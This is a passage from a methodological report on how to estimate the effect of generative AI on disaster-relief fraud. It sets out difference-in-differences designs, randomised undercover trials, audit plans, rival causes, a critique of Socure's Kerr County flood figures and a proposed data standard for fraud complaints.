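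Disaster fraud is even harder to study this way, because weekly counts mostly rise and fall with the storms. The way cases are selected can also create a trend. GAO searched a news and legal database for disaster scam prosecutions from 2023 to 2025 but made only targeted searches for earlier years. That was reasonable for finding examples, but counting those examples by year would show a rise just after ChatGPT's release.

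### Remote fraud and doorstep fraud

A comparison group can account for changes that affect all disaster fraud. Generative AI should help a scammer who works by telephone, text or website more than a bogus builder who has to visit the house. Researchers can therefore use a method called difference in differences, which takes the growth in doorstep fraud as an estimate of how much remote fraud would have grown without AI.

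In this invented example, the rates are frauds per 1,000 aid applicants.

| | Storms before generative AI | Recent storms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote fraud | 10 | 18 | 1.8 |
| Doorstep fraud | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |

The excess ratio is $1.8 / 1.2 = 1.5$. If remote fraud had grown by 20 percent, as doorstep fraud did, the rate would have been 12 instead of 18, so the estimated uplift is 6 frauds per 1,000 applicants. Subtracting the changes instead gives an uplift of 7, because remote fraud rose by 8 and doorstep fraud by 1. Researchers should choose the method before they see the data.

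The estimate is too low if AI also helped the doorstep crews. A bogus builder can use a chatbot to write advertisements and contracts, or an image generator to make photographs of past jobs. Suppose AI caused the entire rise in doorstep fraud from 5 to 6. Without AI, doorstep fraud would have stayed at 5, and remote fraud, by the same reasoning, at 10. The true ratio for remote fraud would be 1.8 and the uplift 8 per 1,000. In general,

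$$\text{estimated ratio} = \frac{\text{AI's effect on remote fraud}}{\text{AI's effect on doorstep fraud}}.$$

If AI raised doorstep fraud by 10 percent, an estimate of 1.5 would imply a true ratio of 1.65 for remote fraud.

The estimate is too high if something other than AI increased only remote fraud. If faster electronic payments alone would have added 25 percent to remote fraud, the baseline would be 15 instead of 12 and the true ratio would be 1.2. Crews may also switch from doorstep to remote fraud because AI makes remote fraud more profitable. That would reduce doorstep fraud, making the baseline for remote fraud too low and the estimated uplift too high.

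Data from older storms can partly test whether a rise in remote fraud has a new cause. In the example, there were 2 remote frauds for every doorstep fraud before generative AI and 3 afterwards. If the ratio had stayed at 2 for a decade, a jump to 3 would be good evidence of a new cause. But if it had risen from 1.4 to 2 in the five years before generative AI, the same percentage growth over the next five years would bring it to about 2.9, leaving only about 5 percent of the later ratio to be explained by something else.

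The comparison also removes changes in reporting, provided they affect both kinds of fraud equally. The closure of the NCDF probably affected them unequally, because a homeowner can still complain about a builder to the state licensing board, whereas someone called by a fake FEMA official has lost the federal hotline set up for disaster fraud. Reports of remote fraud could therefore fall relative to those of doorstep fraud even if both kinds continued as before.

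IC3's crime types do not record whether an offender came to the house, and neither did the NCDF categories that GAO counted. Researchers would have to read the complaints one by one to find out.

### Comparing languages and release dates

AI should add most to fraud in languages that few foreign scammers could write well. Researchers could compare the growth in scams in Japanese or Vietnamese with the growth in English. This would measure only the difference in AI's effect between the languages. If AI raised English scams by 30 percent and made Japanese ones 2.6 times as common, the comparison would give a ratio of 2.0 and miss the effect on English.

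Scams in one language can also grow because criminals who already speak it become more active. In November 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were impersonating American health insurers and Chinese police to target Chinese speakers in the United States. Translation software might not be the cause of a rise in such calls. Comparing languages within one disaster would help, because everyone in a flooded county has the same aid programmes. Researchers would still need to check that officials had issued scam warnings in every language, since a warning only in English could lower the rate of scams in English and make AI's effect on the other languages look larger.

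If AI caused increases in fraud, they should follow the order in which the tools were released, with forged photographs rising first, then machine-written letters, then cloned voices. This is a more specific prediction than a general rise in fraud after 2022. If all three rose together, a common cause such as looser checks would be more likely. However, few large disasters happened close to the release dates, and gradual adoption blurs the order, so insurers' everyday claims would probably provide a better test than disaster claims.

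The sudden loss of an AI tool would be easier to study than its arrival. Most of the criminals Hughes and colleagues studied relied on mainstream AI products, so an outage at a large provider would interrupt many of them at once. If an outage happened in the weeks after a hurricane, telephone companies could count suspected scam texts by the hour. If the number fell during the outage and recovered afterwards, a change in aid rules would be an unlikely explanation. A steady count would not be evidence that scammers were working without AI, because crews that run AI on their own computers would be unaffected.

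### Randomised trials

Investigators can randomise their own test applications, although they cannot randomise which real fraudsters use AI. GAO's ten undercover applications in 2008 are a model. In a new version, testers would prepare 200 false applications for aid. Half, chosen at random, would include documents made with generative AI, and the rest would include documents made with ordinary editing software. Both groups of testers would have the same time and budget. FEMA's leaders would know about the trial, but the staff who handled the applications would not.

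With 100 applications in each group, the trial would usually detect a rise in the acceptance rate from 10 to 25 percent. The same staff would review both groups under the same rules in the same weeks, so those factors could not explain a difference. The trial would not show how many criminals use AI or whether easier forgery tempts more people to try fraud. Professional testers may also be better or worse than real fraudsters at using the tools.

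A trial can test other steps in the same way. For example, testers could phone a call centre and ask to change the bank account on an aid application, using a cloned voice in half of the calls and their own voices in the rest. The trial would need test accounts so that no survivor's payment is sent to the wrong account.

### Repeating the 2006 audit

GAO's 2006 audit remains the best model for measuring false aid claims. A repeat should use the original tests so that the results are comparable. It should report any new tests, such as checks for stolen identities and undeclared insurance, separately. But a comparison between 2006 and today would mostly reflect twenty years of changes in FEMA's controls.

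A better plan would be to audit two sets of payments at the same time, one from storms between 2017 and 2021 and one from recent storms. Investigators would ask the employer, landlord or utility company named on each document whether the document was genuine. That works for old files, whereas neighbours may not remember who lived in a house eight years ago. About 1,050 payments from each period would give a good chance of detecting a rise in false documents from 5 to 8 percent. The plan works only if FEMA kept the documents. It would also miss false claims that used no document, so the original tests of address and identity would still be needed.

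The audit alone would show only how much fraud there was. Combining it with the undercover trial would give an estimate of how much AI added. Suppose the audit implies that FEMA paid 2,000 claims with forged documents after a storm, and the trial finds that 60 percent of AI forgeries and 30 percent of ordinary ones succeed.

| Share of attempts that used AI | Attempts needed for 2,000 payments | Payments expected without AI | Uplift |
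|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,333 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Half | 4,444 | 1,333 | 667 |
| None | 6,667 | 2,000 | 0 |

The share of attempts that used AI is the hardest number to find, though examiners could estimate it from the forged documents in the audit. The table is also based on the assumption that fraudsters would have made the same number of attempts without AI. If AI drew in new fraudsters, uplift would be larger.

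### Rival causes

Several changes unrelated to AI since 2022 could have altered disaster fraud or reports of it. The Small Business Administration (SBA), which lends to disaster survivors, changed its lending rules in 2023, and FEMA updated its rules in 2024, according to *GAO Tells SBA To Fix Inconsistent Disaster Loan Outreach To Survivors*. Not all survivors heard about the changes. Brohi (2026), in *GAO warning*, reports that SBA's two field centres failed to update their public information consistently. Two storms in the same year could therefore have had different numbers of applicants for reasons unrelated to damage or fraud.

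FEMA's staff also fell 17 percent, from 25,134 employees in fiscal year 2025 to 20,968 in April 2026, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Government Watchdog Dings FEMA for Staff Reductions and Lack of Planning*. A smaller staff could let more false claims through and discover fewer of them, so recorded fraud could fall while actual fraud rose.

E&E News' *FEMA said it answered the phone during the Texas floods* reports that the agency answered 99 percent of calls to its helpline for the Los Angeles fires over three weeks in January 2025, but that most callers did not get through during the Texas floods that July. A stranger's offer to help with a FEMA application is more appealing to someone who can't reach the agency, so impostors could have done better in Texas without better technology.

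Payment methods have changed too. Among people aged 60 and over, IC3 complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency rose from 16,968 in 2023 to 42,271 in 2025, and the losses rose from $1.65 billion to $4.35 billion. Cryptocurrency payments are hard to reverse, so their spread could increase fraud even without AI. But AI-written investment pitches may have persuaded some of these victims to buy cryptocurrency, so adjusting for payment method could remove part of the uplift the study is trying to measure.

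The economy also matters. Raval and Rosenbaum found that a 10 percent rise in local employment goes with about 30 percent more complaints about investment scams. *Scam GPT* (Swartz, Marwick and Larson, 2025) argues that, alongside the effects of AI, economic and cultural shifts have made people more willing to take risks and more vulnerable to deception.

Publicity and enforcement differ between disasters. After the 2025 Los Angeles fires, the federal government set up a task force to investigate fire-related crimes, including scams, according to GAO. Some local police carry cards about scams to give survivors, and FEMA's mobile app can send alerts. These efforts probably both reduce fraud and increase reporting of it, so a disaster with a strong campaign could appear to have more fraud than one with none.

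Banks and agencies also use AI. FedPayments Improvement, a Federal Reserve website about payments, describes generative AI as both an addition to existing fraud detection and a tool for more convincing scams. Uplift includes the effects of defenders' AI, so a study needs to separate them out only when it tries to measure how much AI helps fraudsters. If a bank stops twice as many fraudulent transfers, its losses could hide a large rise in attempts, so researchers need counts of blocked attempts as well as losses.

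The comparison between remote and doorstep fraud removes few of these rival causes.

| Rival cause | Likely effect on recorded fraud | Does comparing remote with doorstep fraud remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| New aid rules | Up or down | Only partly, because the rules affect aid claims more than builders |
| Fewer FEMA staff | Up or down | No, because FEMA does not police builders |
| Payments that are hard to reverse | Up | No, because they help remote scammers most |
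| Warnings and task forces | Up at first | Yes, if they cover both kinds of fraud |
| Closure of the NCDF | Down | No, because state boards still take complaints about builders |
| Defenders' AI | Down | No, because filters block messages and not visits |

Researchers could control for more of the other changes by comparing disasters under the same rules, or by choosing two remote frauds that differ mainly in how much AI could help. For example, a fake charity that has to answer donors' questions should gain more from chatbots than one that only posts a payment link.

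### The Socure study of the Texas floods

The most detailed recent figures on fraud after a single disaster come from Socure, a company that sells identity checks. *Exploiting Disaster* (Cook, 2025) reports Socure's analysis of applications to banks, payment companies and relief agencies that gave addresses in Kerr County, Texas, between June 1 and October 1, 2025. Floods struck the county on July 4. Socure counted an application as fraud if its own software scored it above 0.99. By this measure, attempts at identity theft rose from 0.4 percent of applications before the flood to 1.5 percent afterwards.

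The size of the increase is uncertain. Socure puts its false positives at "better than 1:1", so almost half of the flagged applications could be honest. If all the flagged applications before the flood were fraudulent but only half of those afterwards were, the true rate would have risen from 0.4 to 0.75 percent, less than double. False positives could plausibly rise after a flood, because survivors who have lost their homes may apply from a motel with a new telephone number, which can look like identity theft.

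The baseline is also unclear. Besides the 0.4 percent, Cook gives a historical identity theft rate of 7.4 percent for the county and says June rates normally range from 1 to 3 percent. The three figures may use different thresholds or denominators, but Cook does not reconcile them. If 7.4 percent were the baseline, the rate would have fallen sharply after the flood.

Part of the rise could come from a change in the mix of applications. After the flood, 28.8 percent of the fraud attempts targeted government disaster relief, a programme that had barely existed in the county in June. If relief applications attract more fraud than credit card applications, the overall rate will rise even with no change in fraud against other types of account.

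Cook also links surges in fraud to announcements about aid. The study's timeline has seven dates between July 4 and September 18, and its text adds an eighth, an announcement on August 21. With eight dates in eleven weeks, many random spikes would fall near one of them. Socure could test the link by checking whether spikes fall near these dates more often than near eight randomly chosen ones.

Even if Socure's figures are accurate, they cannot show an AI effect, because generative AI was in wide use in both June and August 2025. Comparing the two months measures what the Texas flood added. To find out what AI added, researchers would need the same ratio for a flood before generative AI, since the rise in Texas could be ordinary for a flood. If attempts rose to 3.75 times their earlier rate in 2025 and to 3 times after a similar flood in 2019, the excess ratio would be 3.75/3, or 1.25.

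The methods that Cook describes in detail needed little AI. One telephone number appeared on 987 applications with 207 invented identities in 25 states. Many of the email addresses were gibberish or did not match the applicant's name. In one attempt to pass an identity check, the fraudster used a fake New York driving licence and held a still picture to the camera instead of taking a selfie. Cook says that AI and deepfakes increasingly help the "identity farms" that produce false identities in bulk, but gives no count. About 6 percent of the fraud came from abroad, and at least 30 percent of that came from a single farm in China, or roughly 2 percent of the total.

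Socure could still produce one of the best available studies of uplift, because it sees applications to many companies and agencies. The other disasters it plans to analyse are from the past year or so, all after ChatGPT's release. If it has kept applications from 2018 to 2021, it could score them with the same software and threshold to provide an earlier baseline. It should also compare flooded counties with nearby ones that did not flood, to remove the effect of national changes in fraud during the same weeks. An outside auditor could check a random sample of the flagged applications, since Socure has a commercial interest in finding fraud.

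### A minimum data standard

Most of these designs need information that agencies seldom record, such as which disaster a complaint concerns. Officials also told GAO that many complaints are second-hand or lack identifying details. The fields below would be enough for the comparisons described here.

| Field | What to record | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster | The federal declaration number, or "none" | Rates for each disaster |
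| Dates | First contact, payment and report | Sorting frauds by when they happened |
| Payer | Programme, insurer, survivor or donor | Separating scams from false claims |
| First contact | Visit, call, text, email, social media or website | Comparing remote with doorstep fraud |
| Language | The language the offender used | Comparing languages |
| Payment | Method, amount, and whether anyone blocked or recovered it | Measuring attempts as well as losses |
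| AI evidence | Victim's belief, examiner's test, seized records, "none found" or "not examined" | Estimating AI use |
| Scheme | A shared number for linked complaints | Counting offenders as well as victims |

"Not examined" needs its own entry because an empty box could mean that an examiner found no AI or that nobody looked. Agencies should also publish the numbers of aid applicants, payments and damaged homes for each disaster, along with the rules in force at the time.

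IC3 could easily adopt part of this by adding a disaster label, like the separate labels it already has for cryptocurrency and AI. It gives each complaint only one crime type, so a false rental listing after a hurricane goes under real estate. An agency that changes a definition should count complaints under both the old and new definitions for at least a year, which would prevent false trends like the apparent collapse in charity fraud.

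A longer form might discourage victims from filing complaints, which would also distort the series. Staff could fill in some fields from the victim's account. An agency could also give the longer form to a random half of its website visitors for a month and compare how many people in each group finish their form.

To create a baseline for the years before 2022, agencies would have to apply the new fields to a random sample of old complaints. The work is most urgent at the FTC, which deletes most entries after five years. Two people should code each complaint independently, without seeing its date, so that their expectations about AI do not affect the results.

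A data standard should also be easier to adopt than the single definition of scams that GAO recommended. Two agencies can disagree about whether a fake insurance adjuster committed a scam and still both record that he called in Spanish nine days after the storm and took $4,000 by bank transfer.
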